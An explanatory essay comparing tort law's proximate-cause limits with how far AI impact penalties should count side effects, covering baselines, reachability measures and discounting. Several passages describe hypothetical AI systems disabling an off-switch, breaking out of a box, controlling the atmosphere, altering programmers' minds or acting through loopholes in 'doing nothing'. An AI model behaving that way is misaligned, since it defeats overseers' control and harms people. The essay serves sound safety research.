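# Proximate Cause and Scope-of-Risk Limits as Models for How Far AI Side-Effect Penalties Should Reach

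## How tort law and impact penalties each meet the problem of remote consequences

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score for changing the world beyond its task. Researchers call these unrequested changes side effects, and the rule that scores them an impact measure. Such a rule is hard to write because every action has endless consequences, almost none of which matter to anybody. Tort law, which requires people who wrongfully injure others to compensate them, faced the same problem long before computers existed. Judges limit liability through a doctrine called proximate cause, which most American law students learn from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a case New York's highest court decided by four votes to three in 1928.

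### The Palsgraf case

In August 1924, Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railroad platform in Brooklyn when a man carrying a package jumped aboard another train as it began to move. He seemed about to fall, so a guard on the car reached out to help him in while a guard on the platform pushed him from behind. The package, which was wrapped in newspaper, fell on the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over scales many feet away that struck Palsgraf. She sued the railroad for its guards' carelessness and won $6,000 from a jury. An intermediate court upheld the verdict by three votes to two, but the Court of Appeals dismissed her claim. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* reprints the two opinions from the Court of Appeals.

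Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guards had not wronged Mrs. Palsgraf. He understood negligence as a relation between a careless person and the people whom the carelessness visibly endangers: "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested that dropping it could hurt somebody far down the platform. The guards may have wronged the parcel's owner (Cardozo doubted even that), but Mrs. Palsgraf could not base her claim on a wrong to him. Cardozo compared the case to one in which a guard stumbles over what looks like a bundle of old newspapers but is actually dynamite. He thought the guard had plainly not wronged a distant passenger, and he saw no reason for a different answer if the bundle were someone's valise, so that kicking it wronged the owner.

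Cardozo's limit therefore applies before a court traces any chain of events. He called the law of causation "foreign to the case" and assumed, without deciding, that a defendant who has wronged a plaintiff might be liable to that plaintiff for every consequence, however extraordinary. Strictly speaking, the *Palsgraf* majority never reached proximate cause, though lawyers cite the case as the leading decision on it.

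Judge William Andrews did reach the question in his dissent. He argued that everyone owes the world at large a duty to refrain from acts that unreasonably threaten others. The guards had broken that duty, so the railroad owed compensation for the proximate results to whoever suffered them. Andrews then had to say where proximate results end. In his example, a boy throws a stone into a pond, the ripples spread, the water level rises, and the pond's history is changed for all eternity. He found no point in that sequence where causation ends. Judges stop tracing it anyway, he wrote, "because of convenience, of public policy, of a rough sense of justice", and he added, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He cited New York's rule on fires. When a careless railroad starts a fire that burns a man's house and then his neighbor's, the man can recover and the neighbor cannot, although the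 same wrong burned both houses just as directly.

Andrews listed some factors a judge might weigh: whether the sequence was natural and continuous, how many other causes intervened, how far away the harm was in time and space, and whether a prudent person would have foreseen it. None of them settled a case alone. In applying foresight, he asked what a prudent person would expect from an explosion rather than from a falling parcel, and on that basis an injury to someone twenty-five or thirty feet away was quite likely. Both judges relied on foresight, but they disagreed about whether the imagined observer judges the danger before the parcel falls or after it explodes.

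### Factual cause and proximate cause

Neither opinion disputed that the push contributed to the injury. If the guards had not pushed, the scales would have stayed upright. Lawyers call an act without which the harm would not have happened a factual cause, and they identify it with the "but for" test. Proximate cause is the further requirement that the harm be closely enough connected to the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the conventional account holds that only the factual cause requirement is truly causal, although lawyers phrase both in causal terms.

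Factual cause by itself excludes very little. In an example from the Open Casebook introduction, a driver named Dante carelessly backs into Priscilla's Porsche in a parking lot. He owes her for the car, and perhaps for the income she loses that day and a rare piece of pottery in the trunk. But Priscilla is a trauma surgeon. While she waits for a taxi, an intern treats her patient, who dies, and the patient's wife loses her husband. All of these losses pass the "but for" test. Most people would not hold Dante liable for all of them, but the test doesn't show where to stop. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Scope of the Risk*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that proximate cause prevents liability where the causal link is so thin that the result is better described as "mere fortuity".

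The term "proximate cause" is misleading because it suggests the nearest cause, yet defendants are often liable even when other causes were nearer to the harm. Jane Stapleton, in *Factual Causation* (2010), traces a worse confusion to the American Law Institute, the private body that publishes the Restatements, which are systematic summaries of American common law. Its first two Restatements of tort law used "legal cause" to cover both whether the breach contributed to the injury and whether the person in breach should answer for it. Some courts treated proximate cause as one part of legal cause, and others did the reverse.

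The Third Restatement covers factual cause and scope of liability in separate chapters. The publisher's page describes the latter as "scope of liability (traditionally called proximate cause)" (American Law Institute, *Torts*), and the Restatement calls the older term a "poor one to describe limits on the scope of liability" (quoted in Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2021). The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, which lawyers call the harm-within-the-risk test.

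The change of label reflects an argument about how judges should justify the limit. Whether the push led to the injury is a question of fact. For Stapleton, where to stop following the consequences is a normative question, and a judge who answers it in causal language can present a choice as a finding and so never defend it. Some legal philosophers disagree and think the limit does reflect something about causes. This section uses the neutral word "cutoff" for any rule that stops counting consequences past some point in a causal chain.

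### The impact penalty

Designers of AI systems came to the problem from another side. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and a designer decides what earns reward. It is fairly easy to reward a robot for crossing a room. The reward for crossing the room contains nothing about the vase that stands in the way. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of the remedy that most proposals share:

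score = task reward − λ × distance(outcome, baseline)

The baseline is the state the designer compares with the actual outcome, usually the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. The distance measures how far the two differ. The nonnegative weight λ (lambda) sets the penalty per unit of distance. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives an early version in different notation, U = u − μR.

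Two situations from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrate the formula, here with invented numbers. In the first, a robot earns 10 points if it walks straight across a room and breaks a vase on the way, and 9 if it takes slightly longer to go around. Breaking the vase puts the world 4 units from the baseline. In the second, the robot earns 20 points for making an omelette, which requires breaking three eggs, each adding 1 unit of distance from the baseline. Doing nothing earns 0 in both situations.

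| Option | Task reward | Distance | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, break the vase | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −18 |
| Walk around the vase | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Make the omelette | 20 | 3 | 20 | 17 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase to gain one point. At λ = 1 it walks around the vase and still makes the omelette, because the reward for cooking far exceeds the penalty for the eggs, while the reward for hurrying is smaller than the penalty for the vase. At λ = 7 the penalty for the eggs exceeds the reward for the omelette, so the robot leaves the kitchen alone. Any weight between 0.25 and about 6.7 gives the behavior the designer wanted, but the designer has to find that range without a table like this one. Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual method, starting with a high λ and lowering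 it until the system does something useful, can jump straight from a system that does nothing to one that is unsafe. Armstrong and Levinstein add a ceiling on the task reward. Without a ceiling, if every paperclip earned a point, the reward for enough paperclips would outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage.

Much of the research concerns the baseline, the state against which a penalty measures change. The simplest baseline is the world's starting state, but it fails when anything other than the system changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating it would permanently change the world from its starting state, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to take the dish away. An inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the system had never acted, removes that reason because the customer eats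 the sushi there too. But if the robot's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, the vase falls and breaks in the inaction baseline. The rescue therefore counts as a deviation, and after collecting its reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have followed had the system done nothing in place of only its latest action. The robot is now penalized once for each action and has no reason to undo a rescue. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. When a robot sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the moment of comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what follows if the system does nothing further, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two simulations,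 called inaction rollouts. Doing nothing is also a poor standard for some tasks, such as driving a car on a highway, an example from Lindner and colleagues.

An impact penalty with an inaction baseline is in effect a numerical version of the "but for" test. A judge asks what would have happened without the act, and the penalty measures how far the real world differs from that one. Both methods fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house, neither is a "but for" cause of the loss. According to Stapleton, American courts adopted the phrase "substantial factor" partly to get around such cases. The same problem would arise with two AI systems that each stand ready to do a job if the other does not. Compared with a world in which the other did the work, each system would have changed almost nothing.

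The distance also needs a definition, since real systems have no ready count of broken things. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, which is the average, over all possible states of the world, of how much harder each has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. In the simplest case, a state is either reachable or it isn't. If a room has ten possible arrangements, four of them with the vase whole, then breaking the vase puts those four permanently out of reach, and the distance is 4/10, or 0.4. Attainable utility preservation, a generalization by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals it might have had, for better or for worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's measure and replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the system runs,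 with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

### Why designers wanted a measure without values

Impact penalties target change in general, rather than only harm, because nobody knows how to write a complete list of harms. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a powerful system told to cure a particular person's cancer could do so by killing her along with the cancer cells. A designer could add a clause against killing anyone, but would then need others against imprisoning people, making them unhappy or taking away their sense of freedom. The list has to lengthen as the system grows more powerful and finds more ways to act, and one omission may be enough for disaster. Krakovna and colleagues make a more everyday version of the argument, that spelling out each possible disruption, or finding them by trial and error, takes a great deal of human effort and is unlikely to keep up with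 complex environments.

This makes a value-agnostic measure attractive, meaning one that uses no information about which outcomes people care about. Such a measure could arguably still protect what people value. Lindner and colleagues report an observation by Rohin Shah and others that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large arbitrary change will more often make things worse than better. On this view, "change little" is a rough stand-in for "do no harm" and is much shorter to specify.

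The same paper gives reasons to doubt how widely the stand-in can be used. It describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste. The system picks whichever reaction yields the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would have released a larger amount of something harmless. No value of λ fixes this, because the distance measure ignores toxicity.

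Experiments with language models have so far tended to rely on value judgments. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents did favors for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. The experimenters penalized these harmful favors, but they had decided in advance whose harm counted, so the penalty was far from value-agnostic. It cut the rate of harm among risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that only reported downstream errors to the agents did about as well or better on harm (25.5% or 20.7%, depending on the kind of report), and the agents granted more than the original 77.5% of favors.

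It is unclear whether a penalty built on the general model needs a cutoff, and whether a designer could draw one without deciding which consequences matter. Judges need a cutoff, because without one Dante would owe money to the family of a patient he never met. The need is less obvious for a penalty, since its designer can also adjust its weight and choose a baseline that cancels whatever would have happened anyway. Andrews would have doubted that anyone could draw a cutoff without judging which consequences matter. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that everything a system does or fails to do has some impact, and say they want "no important impact", but a value-agnostic measure cannot rely on a judgment of what is important.

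Tort law and impact penalties differ in timing. The judges in *Palsgraf* were deciding who should bear the cost of an injury that a particular woman had suffered almost four years earlier. An impact penalty applies before the system chooses an action, and it relies on predictions that may be wrong. Another difference is that tort liability begins from a breach. Cardozo wrote that the consequences "must first be rooted in a wrong", whereas the penalty formula has no term for wrongdoing and penalizes innocent and culpable changes alike.

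Tort rules also guide conduct in advance, so the contrast in timing is not absolute. Stapleton describes the duty of care as something on which a lawyer could advise a client before the client acts. But few people look for harms that fall just outside the limits of liability, whereas a system that maximizes a score will choose such harms whenever they raise its score. A court that overlooks a delayed injury leaves one victim without compensation, but a penalty that overlooks the delayed breaking of a vase makes the conveyor belt the place where the system is penalized least for putting one.

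## What goes wrong when a penalty has no cutoff

An impact penalty without a cutoff counts every change an action causes, however remote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued against such penalties since at least 2012, when he disputed a proposal by Stuart Armstrong. A penalty without a cutoff fails in different ways depending on how the designer measures change and how capable the system is.

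### Saturation

Suppose the distance is the share of things in the world that end up different from the baseline. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) gives an example of how quickly such a measure reaches its maximum. A plant in Armstrong's back garden affects the particles around it, those particles affect others, and within eight minutes the atoms of the sun are in different positions than if he had grown another species, or even thought of the wrong name for the plant.

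If a penalty counts every atom that an action eventually changes, a robot that waters a plant receives the same penalty as a robot that burns down a house. The penalty saturates, which means that every action receives the maximum and the penalty gives the system no reason to prefer one action to another.

Suppose a system can follow a careful plan worth 9 points of task reward, follow a reckless plan worth 10, or do nothing. Doing nothing earns 0 and incurs no penalty because it matches the baseline. Either plan changes everything, so either incurs the full penalty λ.

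| Option | Task reward | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 9.5 | Score, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 9 | 4 | −0.5 | −11 |
| Reckless plan | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reckless plan scores one point higher than the careful one at every λ, because both receive the same penalty. The system chooses the reckless plan when λ is below 10 and does nothing when λ is above 10, so no λ makes it choose the careful plan. Many values of λ worked in the vase example because breaking the vase drew a larger penalty than sparing it, and raising λ widened that gap.

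Designers might not discover this in testing, because in a weak system's simple model of the world, most actions touch only a few things. If the careful plan changes 2% of the things in that model and the reckless plan changes 40%, then at λ = 5 the plans score 8.9 and 8, so the system chooses the careful one and the penalty seems to work. A more capable system that has learned enough physics will conclude that both plans change everything. The plans will then score 4 and 5, as in the table, and the system will switch to the reckless one, perhaps when people can no longer easily shut it down.

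A very high λ also causes a problem because "doing nothing" is hard to define. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2012 discussion that a computer's circuits emit electromagnetic radiation and that its display changes at one moment rather than another. If the definition leaves such details open, a system that faces an enormous penalty for every official action has a reason to pursue its goals through those details while still counting as doing nothing.

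### Permissiveness in chaotic systems

A designer can try to avoid saturation by measuring how far things move instead of how many. Shifting an atom in the sun by a tiny fraction of its width would then add almost nothing to the penalty, and the robot that waters the plant would again score better than the one that burns down the house.

This repair fails because weather is chaotic. Tiny differences soon grow into large ones, so a butterfly's wingbeat may decide whether a hurricane forms on the other side of the world a year later. Air that the robot disturbs on Monday will eventually be about as far from its baseline position as air can get, and further disturbances will then add nothing to the distance. The penalty is therefore permissive toward deliberate harm. A system that wants a particular building gone could raise a storm on purpose and receive about the same penalty as it would for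 stirring the air. The penalty would include the ruined building, but also every building elsewhere that the altered weather had ruined or spared, and one more hardly affects that total.

### Stasis incentives

So far the system has had no power over the remote effects of its actions. A system that can control them may raise its score by doing so. Suppose it earns 20 points for painting a fleet of cars. The paint adds 10 units of distance, the altered weather adds 1,000, and λ is 0.01, so painting the cars scores 9.9. But the system could build machines that keep the atmosphere on the course it would have taken if the cars had not been painted. If the machines add 300 units and remove the 1,000, the score rises to 16.9, so the system builds them.

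If the penalty had excluded the weather, painting alone would have scored 19.9 and painting with the machines would still have scored 16.9. The system takes control of the atmosphere only because the penalty counts remote effects.

A penalty with no cutoff can create a stasis incentive, a reason to keep the world from changing. The system might alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle. It might spread across the galaxy to keep everything outside human bodies close to its default state. Asked to cure cancer, it might cause enough other deaths to leave the annual total unchanged. In a milder form, which researchers call clinginess, the system only stops other people from causing changes.

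A plan of this kind needs abilities that no current system is known to have. It also works only if the penalty for the remote effects is larger than the penalty for the machinery that suppresses them, and Armstrong's critics and defenders argued about whether a designer could prevent that.

### The 2012 exchange

Armstrong wanted a system whose existence would make little difference to the future. He imagined one that is rewarded for making paperclips, up to a thousand. Its only action is to write the program for a second system that will make them. A random event may erase the program before it reaches the second system. The first system predicts what will happen if the program arrives and what will happen if it is erased, and the penalty depends on the difference between the two predictions.

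No future that contains the second system exactly matches one that lacks it, so Armstrong proposed grouping similar futures. The groups would depend on a huge number of measurements, such as national incomes, the volume of sewage in each city and the ticket prices of traveling circuses. The penalty would apply only if the system's program made some groups more or less likely. Changes too small for any measurement to register would not count, so the grouping acts partly as a cutoff.

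Yudkowsky replied that the system would end up using nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto its old path. He called a huge penalty over the world "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, answered that the system can always do nothing, so if its task reward cannot exceed 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. The designer only needs a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan a smaller one. In the painting example, if the weather machines added 2,000 units of penalty instead of 300, building them would score below zero, and the system would leave the atmosphere alone. But if the weather added 2,000 units, painting the cars would score below zero too. Yudkowsky made this objection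 to Christiano, arguing that butterfly effects spread even from a sealed box, so ordinary plans would get the same enormous penalty.

Yudkowsky then gave an example in which someone asks a system whether a certain computer program ever halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The system foresaw this, so it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Christiano doubted that the sneeze would shift the predicted probability of a hurricane, since so many other causes of equal weight remain uncertain. Another commenter suggested a more predictable chain, in which the answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy.

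According to Armstrong, a system that could foresee such consequences would predict that any informative answer would cause a large deviation, so it would give none. He also wanted the penalty to depend on the largest deviation at any moment, because an average over time would let a system take over the world briefly and then clean up. He worried most that designers might not find enough measurements to cover all the ways a system could misbehave.

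His answer protects Florida, but the system gives no answer whenever the answer would matter. As in the table's last column, the penalty is so high that doing nothing scores best. Armstrong accepted that the system should be useful as well as safe, but the 2013 follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, leaves getting useful work out of it as the next step. In that paper, an explosion destroys any paperclips the system makes, and nobody observes it at work.

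### The economic argument about scope of liability

Economists have studied the same question in people by asking how their behavior changes when liability reaches further. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady, 2013) reports that legal scholars had published hundreds of articles on proximate cause without coherently explaining the policy behind it, and that they spoke of "crushing liability" without making clear what it would crush. *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 1980) treats the idea formally and separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do.

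The closest legal counterpart to an impact penalty is strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) summarizes what happens when the limit on liability is too wide or too narrow. If people must pay for every harm, including harms that no amount of care could have prevented, they will not take too much care, because extra care does not reduce what they owe for those harms. But they may give up the activity altogether. A car manufacturer that had to pay for accidents caused by bad roads would make fewer cars, and the cars would be no safer. If the limit is too narrow, people take too little care and may also engage in the activity too much, because they do not bear its full cost.

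An earlier version of *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) borrows an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. A stadium owner builds a 9-foot fence when it should be 10 feet high. If a ball crosses at 9.5 feet and hits someone, the injury happens because the fence is too low. A ball that crosses at 12 feet would have cleared the proper fence too. Making the owner pay for injuries from these higher balls adds the same amount to the owner's costs with either fence, so it gives the owner no extra reason to build the taller one, but it may persuade the owner to close the stadium.

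The same reasoning applies to the careful and reckless plans if the system replaces the flat penalty with an expected penalty. Each plan has some probability of causing a remote harm that carries a 100-point penalty, so a plan with a 4% chance of causing it loses 4 points. Doing nothing carries no such risk.

| Option | Score, remote harm left out | Score, 4% under either plan | Score, 12% under either plan | Score, 1% if careful, 6% if reckless |
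|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 9 | 5 | −3 | 8 |
| Reckless plan | 10 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the harm is equally likely under both plans, the reckless plan stays one point ahead, as it should, because it is no more dangerous than the careful plan in those columns. Raising the probability from 4% to 12% changes only whether acting is worthwhile. A saturated penalty has the same effect, since it lowers every plan's score by the same amount and can only make the system stop. In the last column the probabilities differ, and counting the harm makes the careful plan the better choice.

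If a remote harm is equally likely under every plan, leaving it out of the penalty does not affect which plan the system picks, though it may affect whether the system acts. If the harm would have happened even if the system had done nothing, the system should not be penalized for it, and an inaction baseline already cancels it. But if the harm happens only because the system acts, and has a 12% chance of happening, the system should do nothing. A penalty that leaves the harm out will let it accept an expected loss of 12 points to gain 10.

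When a harm is more likely under one plan than another, leaving it out of the penalty removes the system's only reason to choose the careful plan. This is true however remote the harm is, so a designer cannot safely ignore a harm a century away if one plan makes it six times as likely as another. The designer can ignore even a nearby harm if every option makes it equally likely.

Grady accepts that limits on liability can preserve worthwhile activities, but he argues that if the purpose of negligence law is to deter negligence, any limit on the scope of liability increases negligent behavior. If the guards in *Palsgraf* had been liable for every consequence of helping passengers onto moving trains, they and others would have been less likely to do it.

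He also doubts that Shavell's model describes the law. The model implies that courts should exclude accidents that precautions do little to prevent, yet courts impose strict liability on activities such as storing explosives partly because reasonable care cannot remove the danger. This objection concerns what judges do and does not affect the arithmetic in the table.

Grady's own explanation for the limits starts from the fact that nobody can be attentive all the time, and a court that looks at one lapse cannot tell whether the person lapses too often. If people had to pay for every consequence of every lapse, they would switch to methods that need less attention, even when those methods are worse. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a restaurant server's hand. The bottler's employees had checked its recycled bottles by eye at several stages, and the court treated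 this as evidence from which a jury could infer that one of them had been inattentive. Grady suggests that a bottler in that position might install an inspection machine that costs more and lets through more dangerous bottles, because the law requires only that a machine be reasonably designed.

An AI system under a penalty could make similar substitutions, replacing a harmless effect that the measure counts heavily with a harmful one that it counts lightly. But Grady's explanation gives only weak support for a cutoff, because a system that compares the predicted results of several plans does not pick the dangerous one through a lapse of attention. Grady notes that the Third Restatement makes people who cause harm intentionally or recklessly liable for a broader range of harms than negligent people. On his reasoning, the system's closest equivalent to a lapse is a wrong prediction.

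### Whether the fault lies in the measure

Shavell's analysis concerns losses, whereas the penalties that saturate count physical changes. Suppose a robot's movements cause next year's storm to hit one county instead of its neighbor. The expected damage is about the same as before, so a penalty on expected damage would be close to zero even without a cutoff. A penalty on physical changes would saturate without a cutoff, because nearly every molecule of air would be in a different place.

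Defenders of impact penalties can therefore reply that the problem is measuring physical change, not the lack of a cutoff. One alternative, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in the system's ability to achieve various goals. Watering a plant may change next year's weather, but it hardly affects what the system can do. Building machines that control the atmosphere would greatly increase what the system can do, and it would be penalized because the measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. The system would then have much less incentive, if any, to keep the world static.

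The reply works less well for the last column of the table, where one plan makes a remote harm six times as likely. Suppose the harm is a slow poison that reaches strangers' groundwater after the task is over. The poison may not change the system's own abilities, in which case both plans get the same penalty and the reckless one wins by a point. The penalty leaves out the harm that should have decided between the plans, even though the designer set no cutoff.

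## Limits by time and distance

The simplest cutoff stops counting consequences after a certain time, distance or number of steps. It would exclude distant effects on the weather from an impact penalty, since the air a robot stirs takes time to grow into a storm, and nobody would have to decide whether the storm matters. It would also exclude contamination from a poison that seeps into groundwater years after the task ends.

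### New York's fire rule

American courts applied a cutoff of this kind to fires. In July 1854 a New York Central engine in Syracuse, carelessly handled or in poor condition, set fire to the railroad's own woodshed. Heat and sparks spread the fire to a house 130 feet away, which burned down, and then to several others. The owner of the first house sued, and in *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866), New York's highest court held that the railroad owed him nothing.

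Judge Hunt imagined a row of houses owned by A, B, C and so on to Z. If sparks from an engine set fire to A's house, the railroad must pay A. Hunt thought nobody would seriously claim that it must also pay everyone down to Z if the fire spread. He distinguished the cases by arguing that a building hit by sparks can be expected to burn, whereas the fire's spread to the next building depends on the heat, the wind and the building materials, which the railroad does not control. He admitted that fires spread fairly often, but still treated everything beyond the railroad's own shed and wood as remote.

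Hunt's limit therefore depended on how many buildings the fire had spread to, not on how far it had traveled. Taken literally, his rule favored a railroad whose own property caught fire first, because the company would have had to pay for the house if the sparks had landed on it directly.

He also wrote that unlimited liability for fires would mean "the destruction of all civilized society", because nearly all fires come from negligence in a broad sense and no private fortune could pay for a burned city. A man can insure his own house but not his neighbor's, he argued, so each owner should insure his own.

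Other states refused to follow *Ryan*. On a dry, windy day in 1867, cinders from a locomotive set fire to a warehouse in an Illinois village, and the fire spread to a building about 200 feet away. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Fent v. Toledo, Peoria & Warsaw Railway Co.* (1871), Chief Justice Lawrence found only two decisions that excused a railroad on these grounds, *Ryan* and a recent Pennsylvania case in which the second building stood just 39 feet from the first.

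Lawrence tested the rule on a forty-acre field set alight by a locomotive. If A owns the whole field, A recovers for all forty acres. If A owns only the twenty acres next to the track and B owns the rest, A recovers and B does not. The fire is the same in both cases, so whether the railroad caused the loss on the far twenty acres would depend on who owned them. The rule would divide a hundred-foot wooden building in the same way if two people each owned half.

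He also rejected the argument about ruin. He wrote that it rested on the assumption that a hundred innocent victims should share a great loss so that the wrongdoer need not bear it. He had never heard of a locomotive's fire destroying a whole town, and he thought careful management made such a disaster unlikely. Illinois instead let the jury decide whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the loss, "whether the house burned was the first or the tenth".

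New York relaxed its own limit six years after *Ryan*, when its Court of Appeals held a railroad liable in *Webb v. R., W. & O.R.R. Co.* (1872) for a fire that spread from its premises to the property next door. But the limit did not disappear, since Andrews still cited it in his 1928 *Palsgraf* dissent.

Andrews treated distance as one factor among several. In the dissent that Open Casebook reprints, he explained that the farther away a harm is in time or space, "the more surely do other causes intervene to affect the result". On this view, distance matters because it roughly indicates how much else contributed. Mrs. Palsgraf was injured immediately after the explosion and a short way down the platform, so distance did not count against her. Time and distance do not appear in the Third Restatement's rule, though it still matters in American environmental law whether some effects are "separate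 in time or place" from a project.

### Time limits in a penalty

Designers of AI systems usually draw the line in time. One way is to fix the length of an episode, which is a single run of the task, so that nothing after the last step affects the score. Another is to use a discount factor, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks each consequence a little more for every step it lies in the future. A harm of 100 that arrives after 100 steps counts as

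100 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 at γ = 0.95, and 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 at γ = 0.99.

Discounting sets no sharp cutoff, but at γ = 0.95 a harm 100 steps away carries almost no weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a standard interpretation in which γ is the probability that the task continues for another step. At γ = 0.95 the system plans as though the task had a 5% chance of ending at each step, so it expects 20 steps on average, compared with 100 at γ = 0.99.

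The effect also depends on how long a step is. If the system acts once a second, 100 steps take less than two minutes, but if it acts once a day, they take more than three months. With the same γ, next week's damage can therefore have almost no weight in one system and a lot of weight in another.

### How relative reachability works

The third kind of time limit, the length of an inaction rollout, is easiest to see in a measure that uses one. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, starts by asking how easily the system could get from one state of the world to another. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

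R(x; y) = γᵣᴺ

and it is 0 if there is no route. The factor γᵣ has its own value, separate from γ. When γᵣ is 1, reachability is simply 1 or 0, depending on whether the system can ever get there. When outcomes are partly random, the measure uses the expected value under the best strategy. The distance between the current state and the baseline is then

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

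The "max" counts only losses in reachability, so a state that has become easier to reach does not make up for one that has become harder to reach.

Suppose a room contains two vases, each either whole or broken, so there are four possible states. From a baseline in which both are whole, the system can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so with γᵣ = 1 the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the distance is 0.75. A simpler measure depends only on whether the system can return to the baseline. Its distance reaches the maximum of 1 once the first vase is broken, so breaking the second adds nothing.

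Which changes a system is penalized for depends on the baseline. The starting-state baseline penalizes the system for changes that other people make, and the inaction baseline gives a robot a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the latest action with doing nothing, avoids both problems.

Delay becomes a problem with the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot puts an intact vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Suppose also that the vase is intact in half of all possible states. The penalties below use γᵣ = 1 and γ = 0.99.

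| Moment | Actual world | Stepwise baseline | Penalty without rollouts | Penalty with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot puts vase on belt | Whole, on belt | Whole, on table | 0 | 0.49 |
| One step later | Whole, on belt | Whole, on belt | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps later | Broken | Broken | 0 | 0 |

Without rollouts, the robot is never penalized for putting the vase on the belt. When it does so, it can still take the vase off, so every state remains reachable, and from the next step on the baseline matches the actual world.

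Inaction rollouts restore the missing penalty, because the vase breaks after two steps in the rollout from the actual state but stays on the table in the rollout from the baseline. The measure compares the two rollouts at every future step k, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights from step 2 onward add up to γ², so the penalty is 0.5 × 0.99², or about 0.49.

The formula discounts later harms. If the belt were longer and the vase broke after 100 steps, the penalty for the same broken vase would fall to 0.18 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.003 at γ = 0.95. Some versions ignore harms entirely after a certain step. Turner's original method compares the two rollouts at a single future step, so it doesn't count anything that happens later. If the rollouts end after 20 steps, the penalty leaves out a harm at step 21.

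Using no rollout can be worse. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which introduced Turner and colleagues' measure, describes a system that disables its off-switch just before it would have been shut down. Without a rollout, the calculation compares only the immediate options and gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing the action with the shutdown it prevents gives 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

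Rollouts can also exaggerate harm because they simulate the system doing nothing after its next action. Lindner and colleagues point out that in such a simulation, a robot that jumps cannot plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the system would do afterward, but leave the choice of rollout policy as an open problem.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid simulations, each designed to elicit one kind of bad behavior from a robot. The robot earned 50 points for completing its task and trained for 10,000 episodes. The Sushi and Vase worlds recreated the two conveyor-belt cases, in which the robot might take the customer's dish or put the rescued vase back on the belt. In the Box world, the shortest path pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, while a slightly longer path left the box movable.

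The table gives the results for relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the robot behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it did the harmful thing.

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

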